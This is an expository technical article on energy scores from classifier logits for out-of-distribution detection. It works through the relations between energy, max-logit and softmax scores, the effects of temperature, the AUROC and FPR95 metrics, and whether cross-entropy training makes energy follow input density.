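# Energy scores from classifier logits as a proxy for input density

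## What is an energy score, and what is it used for?

The energy score is a single number that summarises the raw outputs of a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers use it to judge whether an input resembles the classifier's training data. If the score is high, the system accepts the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it abstains and can pass the input to a person. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the score as a replacement for the probability that a classifier assigns to its own answer. The score can be used with an existing classifier without further training.

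An ordinary classifier cannot abstain. If it has learned ten kinds of object, it will put one of those ten labels on any picture, including a picture of an eleventh kind. This behavior rests on the premise that inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Real inputs often violate this assumption. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a doctor.

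### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For image classifiers, researchers usually decide by label. A picture of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals because none of the available labels is right. Blurry photographs follow a different distribution from sharp ones, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering nearly 40 detection methods, count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the correct label.

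OOD inputs are also divided into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in style. A common test case is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, lists CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits, house numbers and surface textures as far-OOD.

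Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, and missing them can do more harm. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an automated diagnosis system that confidently classifies a new disease as a known one. The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a convention. The thousand classes in ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection, are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort other datasets into near and far by meaning. They sorted them by how well existing detectors performed, so "near-OOD" on that benchmark refers to the datasets that were harder for those detectors.

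### Softmax probability as the baseline

For an input x, a classifier with K classes produces K unnormalised numbers, one per class, which researchers call logits and write f_1(x) to f_K(x). A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

To decide whether to answer or abstain, a system also needs a scoring function, which gives each input one number, and a threshold below which it abstains. Developers can set the threshold using only in-distribution data, for instance at the level that accepts 95% of it, so they don't need examples of unfamiliar inputs.

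The simplest scoring function is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the K probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel established it as the baseline in 2016. They trained classifiers on images, text and speech, then compared the MSPs for inputs like the training data with those for inputs from other sources. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%, so the MSP was a poor measure of confidence. But a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, so the MSP still ranked inputs fairly well.

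The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be close to 1 on an unfamiliar input because softmax depends only on the differences between the known classes' logits. In a ten-class classifier, a logit that leads each of the other nine by 7 gives an MSP of 0.992, whether the leading logit is 12 and the rest are 5 or the leading logit is 1 and the rest are −6. The exponential also magnifies small leads, so the output is rarely close to uniform.

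Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, a common family of neural networks whose units leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. An input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually stays inside one region, where each logit changes linearly with the factor at its own rate. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows without limit, so the MSP tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients in the region.

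The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values have a fixed range, but image classifiers show a milder form of the same tendency. Hein and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise.

### From logits to the energy score

The energy score starts from the same logits and skips the normalisation. The free energy of an input is

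E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

where T is a positive constant, the temperature. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000, found that larger ones made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart, and recommended T = 1, which leaves nothing to tune. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax formula, the very quantity by which softmax divides.

Lower free energy means a more familiar input. Most scores are higher for more familiar inputs, so the energy score reverses the sign to match, S(x) = −E(x). Papers use the term inconsistently. Liu and colleagues often call E(x) itself the "energy score", though their detector compares −E(x) with the threshold. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant-disease classifiers, uses E(x) as its score without reversing the sign, so high values indicate unfamiliar inputs.

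Suppose a three-class classifier gives input A logits of 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 148.4/158.5, or 0.936. The natural logarithm of 158.5 is 5.07, so the free energy is −5.07 and the energy score is 5.07. Input B has logits of 2, −1 and −2, each 3 lower than A's.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Free energy E(x) | Energy score S(x) |
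|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | −5.07 | 5.07 |
| B | 2, −1, −2 | 0.936 | −2.07 | 2.07 |

Softmax gives A and B the same probabilities because a number subtracted from every logit cancels out of the fraction. The energy score falls by exactly that number. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. This pair was chosen as an illustration, so experiments are needed to test whether the extra information helps across whole datasets.

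Because the energy score needs only the logits, it is easy to add to an existing system, and researchers have used it for several purposes besides abstention. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a training method that uses two energy thresholds to sort unlabelled images into three groups, then trains on one group as in-distribution data and another as OOD data. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector that uses energy as one of several signals. The detector first subtracts from each logit its average over in-distribution data, because some classes receive systematically larger logits whatever the input, and a raw energy score mixes this bias with the evidence about the input.

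### How to compare two scores

Comparisons mainly use two measures. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs; lower is better. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

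Suppose a test has twenty in-distribution images and five OOD images. Three of the in-distribution images score 2, 4 and 5, and the other seventeen score above 6. The OOD images score 1, 2.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. The highest threshold that accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution images is just under 4. The OOD images at 4.5 and 6 also pass, so the FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. There are 100 ways to pair an in-distribution image with an OOD image, and the in-distribution image scores higher in 93 of them, so the AUROC is 0.93.

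FPR95 depends on which group counts as "positive". Liu and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching at least 95% of the five OOD images means catching all five. The threshold has to rise to 6, which wrongly flags three of the twenty in-distribution images, so the FPR95 for the same data becomes 15%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, and stays at 0.93 here.

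AUROC and FPR95 can also disagree, because AUROC takes in every pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas FPR95 depends on one threshold, set by the lowest-scoring familiar inputs. In Liu and colleagues' test of a CIFAR-10 classifier against texture images, switching from MSP to the energy score improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. A developer who needs a threshold near the one FPR95 uses would prefer the energy score in this case, but one who has not yet chosen a threshold might well not.

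Both measures depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. AUROC compares pairs of scores, and applying a strictly increasing function to every score doesn't change which one in a pair is higher. For FPR95, the threshold moves with the scores. If we replace every score in the example with its exponential, the threshold of 4 becomes 54.6, the OOD image at 4.5 moves to 90.0, and the same two OOD images pass. More generally, Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of in-distribution and OOD data if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and in that case their false positive rates also agree at every true positive rate.

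Adding a constant to every energy score, or taking the logarithm of every MSP, therefore doesn't affect detection. Reversing the sign does, turning an AUROC of 0.93 into 0.07. Adding a different amount for each input can also change detection. Going from MSP to energy does this, which is why A and B have the same MSP but energy scores that differ by 3.

### The origin of the score, and the claim about density

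The terminology comes from energy-based models, which *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) presents as a general framework for machine learning. Such a model assigns a number, the energy, to each combination of variables, for example an image and a label. Low energy means that the two fit together. Energies have arbitrary units. To convert them to probabilities, one takes the exponential of each negative energy and divides by the total, which gives the Gibbs distribution from statistical physics. The free energy is the logarithm of that total, up to sign and scale, and its sign in the tutorial is the opposite of the one Liu and colleagues use. LeCun and colleagues also warn that the quality of the probabilities depends on how the model learned its energies from data, and that the conversion does not improve them.

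Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, applied this reading to ordinary classifiers. They treated the negative logit −f_k(x) as the energy of input x together with class k. Summing over the classes then produces a probability density over the inputs alone, a function that is large where inputs are common and small where they are rare:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

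Here Z is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for every input. With T = 1, the energy score is therefore log p(x) plus a constant, which does not affect detection because it does not change how inputs rank. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their networks to fit this density as well as to classify.

Liu and colleagues dropped that second objective and computed the score from classifiers with standard training only. One reviewer of their paper, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (NeurIPS 2020), remarked that for detection the score was identical to Grathwohl and colleagues' log p(x). Another asked for a more formal version of the paper's key observation, or a synthetic experiment to validate it.

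The abstract of the 2020 paper describes energy scores, unlike softmax confidence, as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". This is the claim to be tested. By the ranking result, the energy score only has to put inputs in the same order as their density does, and need not equal the density or its logarithm.

Later work often treats the claim as established. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration in deep learning, repeats it almost word for word. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses free energy in methods that return a set of candidate labels instead of one. It states the claim as a formal proposition, but about the "model-implied" density. That version follows from the definition of p(x) above and would hold even for a network with random weights. A system that has to recognise unfamiliar inputs needs the score to follow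 the density of the classifier's training data, which the definition alone does not guarantee.

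## How are the energy score, the largest logit and the softmax probability related?

The energy score S(x), the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the max-logit score, which is the largest logit, are all computed from the same K logits. A few lines of algebra relate them, and Liu and colleagues base their theoretical case against softmax probability on one of those lines. The temperature T is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

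### The energy score and the largest logit

Write f_max(x) for the largest logit. The MSP is exp(f_max(x)) divided by Σ_j exp(f_j(x)), and the logarithm of that sum is S(x). Taking logarithms gives log MSP(x) = f_max(x) − S(x), or

S(x) = f_max(x) − log MSP(x)

The MSP is at most 1, so −log MSP is never negative and the energy score is never below the largest logit. The MSP is also at least 1/K, because the largest of K numbers that add up to 1 cannot be less than their average. The correction is therefore at most log K:

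f_max(x) ≤ S(x) ≤ f_max(x) + log K

*Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) describes these bounds as well known. The energy score reaches the upper bound when all the logits are equal, and approaches the lower bound as the probability of one class approaches 1. The bounds are 2.3 apart for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

When the classifier labels an input confidently, the energy score and the largest logit are almost equal. The energy score exceeds the largest logit by 0.01 when the MSP is 0.99, by 0.11 when it is 0.9 and by 0.69 when it is 0.5. Even for unconfident inputs, the two scores rank a pair of inputs the same way if their largest logits differ by more than log K.

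The correction grows as confidence falls, so the energy score adds more to the largest logit for unconfident inputs. In detection, the energy score can therefore fix a max-logit error only on pairs of inputs that the MSP also ranks wrongly. If the energy score ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one and the max-logit score ranks them the other way, the correction must be larger for the familiar input, so its MSP must be lower.

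Rearranging the identity gives f_max(x) = S(x) + log MSP(x), so if the energy score and MSP both rank one input above another, the max-logit score does too.

The three scores also treat the remaining logits differently. If a logit other than the largest rises by a small amount δ, and its class has probability p_k, then S rises by about p_k·δ, log MSP falls by the same amount and f_max does not move. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, make the same point about signs and argue that the right sign varies from one model to another. They compared the scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, by the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted (FPR95, lower is better):

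| Classifier | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

A different score works best for each classifier, although the identity holds exactly in all three. Which score works best depends on the values of the smaller logits for unfamiliar inputs. In ResNet-50d, the second-largest logit barely separated ImageNet photographs from wildlife photographs in the iNaturalist collection, while the 190th, 350th and 900th largest separated them about as well as the largest. In another classifier, Eva, the 190th and 900th separated the two sets but the 350th did not. No fixed rule for combining the logits, including log-sum-exp, can suit all of these models.

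### What softmax leaves out

The softmax formula says that log p_k(x) = f_k(x) − S(x) for every class k. Averaging over the K classes turns the logits into their mean, f_mean(x), and leaves S(x) unchanged, so

S(x) = f_mean(x) − (1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)

The second term depends only on the softmax output. That output also determines every difference between logits, since log p_j − log p_k = f_j − f_k, so the K probabilities and the mean logit together determine all K logits. The mean logit is the only part of the energy score that the softmax output does not contain.

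This narrows the density claim considerably. Any information the energy score has about how common an input is that can't be computed from the softmax probabilities must be in the mean logit. Ordinary training often leaves the mean logit close to zero for every input because of the training loss, as the next section explains.

The second term behaves somewhat like a confidence score. It takes its smallest value, log K, when the softmax output is uniform, and it grows as the output moves away from uniform. With two classes and logits that sum to zero, it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. The logits are then a and −a, with a ≥ 0, and

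S = log(exp(a) + exp(−a)), MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a))

In this case, the energy score and MSP both increase with a, so they rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. The max-logit score is a itself, so it gives the same results.

The agreement fails if the logits do not sum to zero. Logits of 5 and 4 give an energy score of 5.31 and an MSP of 0.73, whereas logits of 2 and −2 give 2.02 and 0.98. It can also fail when there are more than two classes. The table below shows four inputs to a three-class classifier.

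| Input | Logits | Mean logit | MSP | Energy score | Energy score after subtracting the mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 11, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.9999 | 11.00 | 7.00 |
| D | 12, 11, 10 | 11 | 0.67 | 12.41 | 1.41 |
| E | 4, 3, −7 | 0 | 0.73 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| F | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.91 | 2.09 | 2.09 |

C has one dominant logit, so the classifier is confident. D has three large logits close together, so the classifier hardly distinguishes the classes. The MSP ranks C far above D, but the energy and max-logit scores rank D above C. This disagreement comes entirely from the 7-point difference in mean logits. Subtracting each input's mean logit makes the energy score rank C above D too.

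Whether D's high mean logit is a sign of familiarity depends on the network and its data, not on the algebra. If familiar inputs tend to raise all the logits together, the energy score correctly ranks D as more familiar. If the mean logit varies for reasons unrelated to familiarity, such as image contrast, the energy score includes noise that softmax would have removed.

E and F both have a mean logit of zero, but F has the higher MSP and E has the higher energy score. E's energy score is higher because of one class with a probability of about 0.00001. The logarithm of that probability is −11.3, and it supplies 3.77 of E's 4.31 points. The MSP depends only on the largest probability, whereas the energy score depends on the logarithms of all of them, which are most negative for the least likely classes.

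The centring in this table differs from that in *TriScore*, a detector that subtracts from each logit its class's average over in-distribution data. That average varies by class but is the same for every input. Subtracting it can change the softmax probabilities, but it shifts every input's mean logit by the same amount, so the mean logits of C and D would still be 7 points apart.

### How temperature changes the ranking

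With a temperature T, the energy score is

S_T(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

The bounds become f_max(x) ≤ S_T(x) ≤ f_max(x) + T log K. As T falls towards 0, the upper bound approaches the lower one, so the score converges to the largest logit.

For large T, each f_k(x)/T is small and exp(f_k/T) is close to 1 + f_k/T + f_k²/(2T²). Summing over the classes, taking the logarithm and multiplying by T gives

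S_T(x) ≈ T log K + f_mean(x) + V(x)/(2T)

where V(x) is the variance of the K logits around their mean. The first term is the same for every input and does not affect the ranking. A very hot energy score therefore orders inputs by mean logit, and by logit variance when the means are equal. Temperature cannot settle the dispute between C and D, because each of D's logits is larger than the corresponding logit of C and D wins at every T.

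The expansion helps to explain why Liu and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 hurt performance. At high T, the largest logit loses its special weight and counts as only one of K logits in the mean, which changes the order of the scores. If the means barely differ between inputs, only the variance is left to separate them. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to more uniform predictions, but a narrower range of scores would not by itself affect FPR95, which depends only on their order. The explanation from the expansion fits their result, though they did not test it.

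Raising the temperature does something else to softmax. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, found that a large T improved detection with softmax scores until the gains levelled off. At large T, its analysis approximates the softmax score, up to constants, as

(U_1 − U_2/(2T)) / T

Here U_1 is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and U_2 is the average squared gap. Familiar images tended to have a larger U_1, which raises their score. But among images with a similar U_1, the familiar ones had a much larger U_2, which lowers the score. A large T shrinks the effect of U_2 until the ranking depends almost entirely on U_1.

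U_1, the average gap between the largest logit and the others, equals (f_max − f_mean) × K/(K−1), so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. At high temperatures, differences in the energy score between inputs depend mainly on the mean logit, while differences in the largest softmax probability depend mainly on how far the largest logit is above the mean. Advice about temperature for one score therefore doesn't apply to the other.

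A recent detector, LogitGap, uses this average gap directly, without a softmax. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposed it based on the observation that unfamiliar inputs often produce flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values elsewhere. LogitGap gives 10.5 to input C and 1.5 to input D, so it ranks them in the same order as the MSP. If the observation holds for a given classifier, high secondary logits should count against an input, but in the energy score they count in its favour. The observation may not hold for every classifier, since energy beat both the other scores on MobileNetV3 in Shijo and colleagues' test.

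*Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a large T instead of keeping the energy score at T = 1, with a network that has seen OOD data in training. It argues that such training already concentrates unfamiliar inputs at the low end of the score, and that a high temperature then smooths the distribution and widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Smoothing alone cannot improve a ranking, so any gain has to come from the way a high T reweights the logits. This does not conflict with the result of Liu and colleagues, who measured the effect of temperature only on a classifier with standard training.

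The temperature T appears twice in the energy formula, as a factor in front of the logarithm and as a divisor inside it. If T is the same for all inputs, the factor only rescales the scores. The factor matters when T varies with the input, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), where the network learns the temperature. That paper drops the factor because it found that the divisor helps separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, while the factor makes them harder to separate.

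The T log K term may explain why. With a hundred classes, raising an input's temperature from 1 to 2 adds 4.6 to that term, which makes the input look more familiar, while dividing its logits by the higher temperature is meant to make it look less familiar.

Scaling up the logits acts like lowering the temperature. Multiplying every logit by a positive number c and computing the energy score at T = 1 gives c times the energy score of the original logits at T = 1/c. As c grows, the score therefore moves towards the largest scaled logit. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) proves a version of this for detectors that multiply the network's last internal activations by a factor before computing the energy score.

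Their lemma is about f_max/S, the largest logit's share of the energy score. It assumes that the final layer adds no constant to the logits and that one logit is positive and larger than all the others. As the factor grows, the largest logit grows proportionally, while the rest of the score, −log MSP, shrinks towards zero because the largest logit's lead over the others widens. The share therefore never falls, and it tends to 1.

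Kim and colleagues also measured the share on ImageNet classifiers. For ResNet-50, it averaged 0.976 on familiar images and 0.923 on unfamiliar ones before scaling, and 1.000 and 0.999 afterwards. They concluded that they could analyse the scaled score using the largest logit alone. This type of energy detector is therefore in effect a max-logit score multiplied by a factor that varies by input.

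Input D has an unscaled share of 0.967, close to ResNet-50's average on familiar images, but its MSP is only 0.67. The share depends on how large the logits are overall, so a high share does not mean that the energy and max-logit scores rank inputs alike.

### Is softmax probability a "biased" score?

Liu and colleagues use the first identity to argue that the energy score should detect unfamiliar inputs better. In terms of the free energy E(x) = −S(x), it reads

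log MSP(x) = E(x) + f_max(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have lower free energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms move in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding f_max produces a "biased scoring function" that no longer follows the density p(x). *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to predict how well a pre-trained model will transfer to a new task, repeats the argument with −log p(x) in place of E(x). It describes the remaining term, f_max(x) − log Z, as "not constant, larger for in-dist x", and concludes that softmax is less reliable for detection.

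The identity is exact, but calling the softmax probability "biased" makes sense only if the energy score is the correct standard. The p(x) in the argument is the density implied by the model, which need not resemble the density of the training data, so a score that departs from it is not necessarily wrong.

The MSP can stay the same as the density rises, despite the minus sign in front of log p(x), because f_max(x) can rise by as much as log p(x) does. This happens from input B to input A in the previous section.

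*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), a study of dialogue systems, presents the same equation as "a theoretical proof" that energy outperforms softmax. It argues that a high largest logit restrains the energy term and so reduces overconfidence. The equation cannot prove this, because it holds for every set of logits, including those for which the MSP is right and the energy score wrong. If C is familiar and D is not, softmax detects the difference and energy ranks the two in the wrong order. However, only energy separates A from B.

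In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity, their largest logits were about 11.19 and 7.10, which account for nearly all of the 4-point gap. The illustration is therefore less persuasive than it looks, because the max-logit score would have shown the gap equally well.

The MSP also ranks the pair correctly. Its two values, 1.0 and 0.99, look alike because probabilities crowd together near 1. Using −log(1 − MSP) keeps the ranking and spreads the values out, giving 4.6 for an MSP of 0.99 and 9.2 for 0.9999. Softmax scores also pile up near 1 in Liu and colleagues' histograms, while energy scores spread out smoothly, but this doesn't show that the MSP ranks inputs worse. Crowding affects the ranking only when rounding produces ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP of a ten-class classifier becomes exactly 1 once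 the largest logit exceeds every other by 20 or more.

The better evidence for the energy score is experimental. With Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. On the network that Grathwohl and colleagues trained to fit p(x), log p(x) did worse than softmax on all three test sets for which Liu and colleagues list both scores. If following p(x) improved detection, log p(x) should have done better than softmax on this network. The AUROCs for log p(x) and softmax were 0.67 and 0.89 on house numbers, 0.67 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, and 0.75 and 0.79 on photographs of celebrities' faces.

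The reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper who had equated energy with log p(x) asked why energy worked so much better in the new experiments than log p(x) had in the earlier ones. The formula was the same in both, so the difference had to come from the networks and how training had affected their logits.

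## Does training with cross-entropy teach a classifier the density of its inputs?

No, minimising cross-entropy does not require a classifier to learn the density of its inputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log p(y | x) for an input x with correct label y, averaged over the training examples. A classifier can reach the lowest possible value of this loss whether its energy scores follow the density of its training data, ignore it or run against it. If energy scores track density in practice, the explanation therefore has to lie in the network's architecture and the path that training takes.

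### The implied density and its normaliser

In terms of the energy score, the density that a classifier's logits imply is

p(x) = exp(S(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(S(x)) dx

The normaliser Z sums exp(S(x)) over every possible input, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values of 256 levels, so the sum covers about 10^7,398 images. The density exists only if Z is finite. If inputs can be any real numbers, a network with constant logits has an infinite Z, but this cannot happen with images because pixel values have a fixed range.

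*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the energy score "provably aligned" with the density because Z is the same for every input. Liu and colleagues also call it that in their conclusion. The proof covers only the density implied by the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues more carefully present a match between the energy and the density of the training data as the ideal case.

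The density of the training data rises only if its energy scores rise relative to those of other inputs. Raising S(x) by 5 for every possible input multiplies Z by e^5 and leaves p(x) unchanged, so low energy on the training data does not by itself imply high density there.

In the formula that Grathwohl and colleagues use to fit a density, the gradient of log p(x) is the gradient of S(x) minus the average gradient of S over inputs drawn from the model's own density. The subtracted term comes from the normalizing constant Z and lowers the score of inputs that the model wrongly treats as common. Cross-entropy has no such term. *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications* (Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues, 2023) says that standard training leaves p(x) "not being optimized at all".

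### One set of predictions, any density

Inputs A and B had the same class probabilities but different energy scores, because their logits differed by the same number for every class. More generally, suppose we add a number c(x) to all K logits, where c can be any function of the input. The factor exp(c(x)) cancels out of the softmax formula, so the class probabilities and the loss on every example stay the same, but the energy score becomes S(x) + c(x).

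The probabilities determine every difference between logits, so the shift c(x) is the only part of the logits they do not determine. Grathwohl and colleagues called this the "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits", and their method uses it to store a density.

Adding c(x) = log q(x) − S(x) to every logit, where q(x) is any density that is positive everywhere, changes the energy score from S(x) to log q(x). Z is then 1, and the implied density is q. The new score ranks inputs from most to least common if q is the true density of the training data, but reverses that ranking if q decreases as the true density increases. The classifiers in these two cases assign the same class probabilities to every input, so they have the same loss.

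A classifier minimizes its expected cross-entropy loss at an input x by predicting the true label frequencies for x, which do not depend on how often x occurs. Suppose that two hospitals collect chest scans, one mostly from adults and the other mostly from children, and that any given scan calls for the same diagnosis at both. The same classifier is then optimal for both hospitals, but its energy score cannot match both input densities.

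Real networks have room for such shifts. In most classifiers the last layer computes

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where h(x) is the vector of activations that the earlier layers produce, usually called the features, w_k is a vector of weights for class k, and b_k is a constant. Adding one vector a to every w_k adds a · h(x) to every logit. Suppose a familiar input has features (3, 1) and an unfamiliar one has features (1, 3). Adding a = (−2, 2) lowers the familiar input's energy score by 4 and raises the other's by 4. If the familiar input was ahead by less than 8 points, it is now behind, and no prediction has changed.

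Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, use an equivalent rescaling to prove that the energy score and the likelihood can be misaligned. To fix this, they give every feature vector a length of 1 and assume that the features of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere, centered on one direction. If the assumption holds and the classes are equally common, a log-sum-exp score equals the log density of the features, up to scale and a constant. The training loss is still cross-entropy, so the density comes from the assumption, and it is a density of features, not images.

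### Does training lower the energy of familiar inputs?

Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect agreement anyway. With T = 1, the loss for one example is

−f_y(x) + log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Minimising cross-entropy raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. The energy score, which is the negative free energy, is a smooth version of the largest logit, and on training data the largest logit is mostly that of the correct class. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" concludes that the loss, overall, pushes down the free energy of in-distribution data.

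One gradient step on the logits is enough to check this. The gradient of the loss is p_y − 1 for the correct logit and p_k for each of the others. As *The Z-loss* (2016) points out, these components sum to zero. A small step of size η therefore raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers each other logit by ηp_k. Since S responds to each logit in proportion to its class probability, the change in the energy score is approximately

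ΔS = η (p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

Take an input with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares sum to 0.54.

| Correct class | p_y − Σ p_k² | Free energy after the step |
|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | 0.16 | Falls by 0.16η |
| Second (0.2) | −0.34 | Rises by 0.34η |
| Third (0.1) | −0.44 | Rises by 0.44η |

The free energy falls only if the first class is correct. More generally, Σ p_k² never exceeds the largest probability, so a step never raises the free energy of an example that the classifier already gets right. Many networks classify nearly all their training examples correctly by the end of training, and for them Liu and colleagues' description of the training set is fair.

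But the formula depends only on the class probabilities and the label, not on how common x is. If labels occur for inputs like x at the rates the classifier predicts, the three cases in the table average to 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.34 − 0.1 × 0.44 = 0. Training then no longer pushes the energy up or down on average, whether such inputs are common or rare.

One argument for the density claim is that a common input gets more training steps than a rare one. In an idealised classifier, this does make the energy score follow the logarithm of the input's frequency. The classifier stores K separate logits for every input, all starting at zero, and always sees the same label for a given input. With small steps, the correct logit's lead over the others eventually grows like log(n·t), where n is the input's frequency and t is the training time. With ten classes, an input that occurs 100 times as often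 as another ends up with a lead that is larger by 4.6 and an energy score that is higher by about 4.1.

Maximum softmax probability does as well there, because it also rises with the lead, and the two scores rank all inputs identically. The effect also requires perfectly consistent labels. If an input gets different labels on different occasions, its logits settle at finite values that match the label rates, and with enough training the energy score no longer depends on how often the input appears.

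A real network does not store separate logits for each input, so a step on one input changes the energy scores of others. If training updates the class weights on an input x, the energy score of another input x′ changes by about

ΔS(x′) = η (h(x) · h(x′)) (p_y(x′) − Σ_k p_k(x) p_k(x′))

Let x have the probabilities in the table, with the first class correct, and let x′ be an unfamiliar input with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The last factor is 0.255 for x′ and 0.16 for x. If the features of x′ overlap with those of x as strongly as the features of x overlap with themselves, the step lowers the free energy of x′ more than that of x. The cross-entropy loss is never computed on x′, so it does not correct this.

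The loss does constrain the overall size of the logits, but that size can also reflect something other than how common an input is. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed images from the logits of a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. Multiplying the logits by a constant altered the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions but largely preserved their content. Larger logits usually mean a higher energy score, so on such a network a blurry photograph of a common object could score lower than a sharp photograph of a rare one. The same paper says there is "no training pressure" for shifts of all the logits to relate systematically to image features.

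### What fixes the mean logit in practice

Since the mean logit is the only part of the energy score that the softmax output lacks, the spare freedom comes down to what training does to the mean logit. In a network with a linear last layer it is

f_mean(x) = w̄ · h(x) + b̄

where w̄ is the average of the K class weight vectors and b̄ is the average of the constants. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_k is (p_k − 1)h(x) for the correct class and p_k h(x) for the others. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these gradients sum to zero over the classes, for every training example. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves w̄ exactly where it started.

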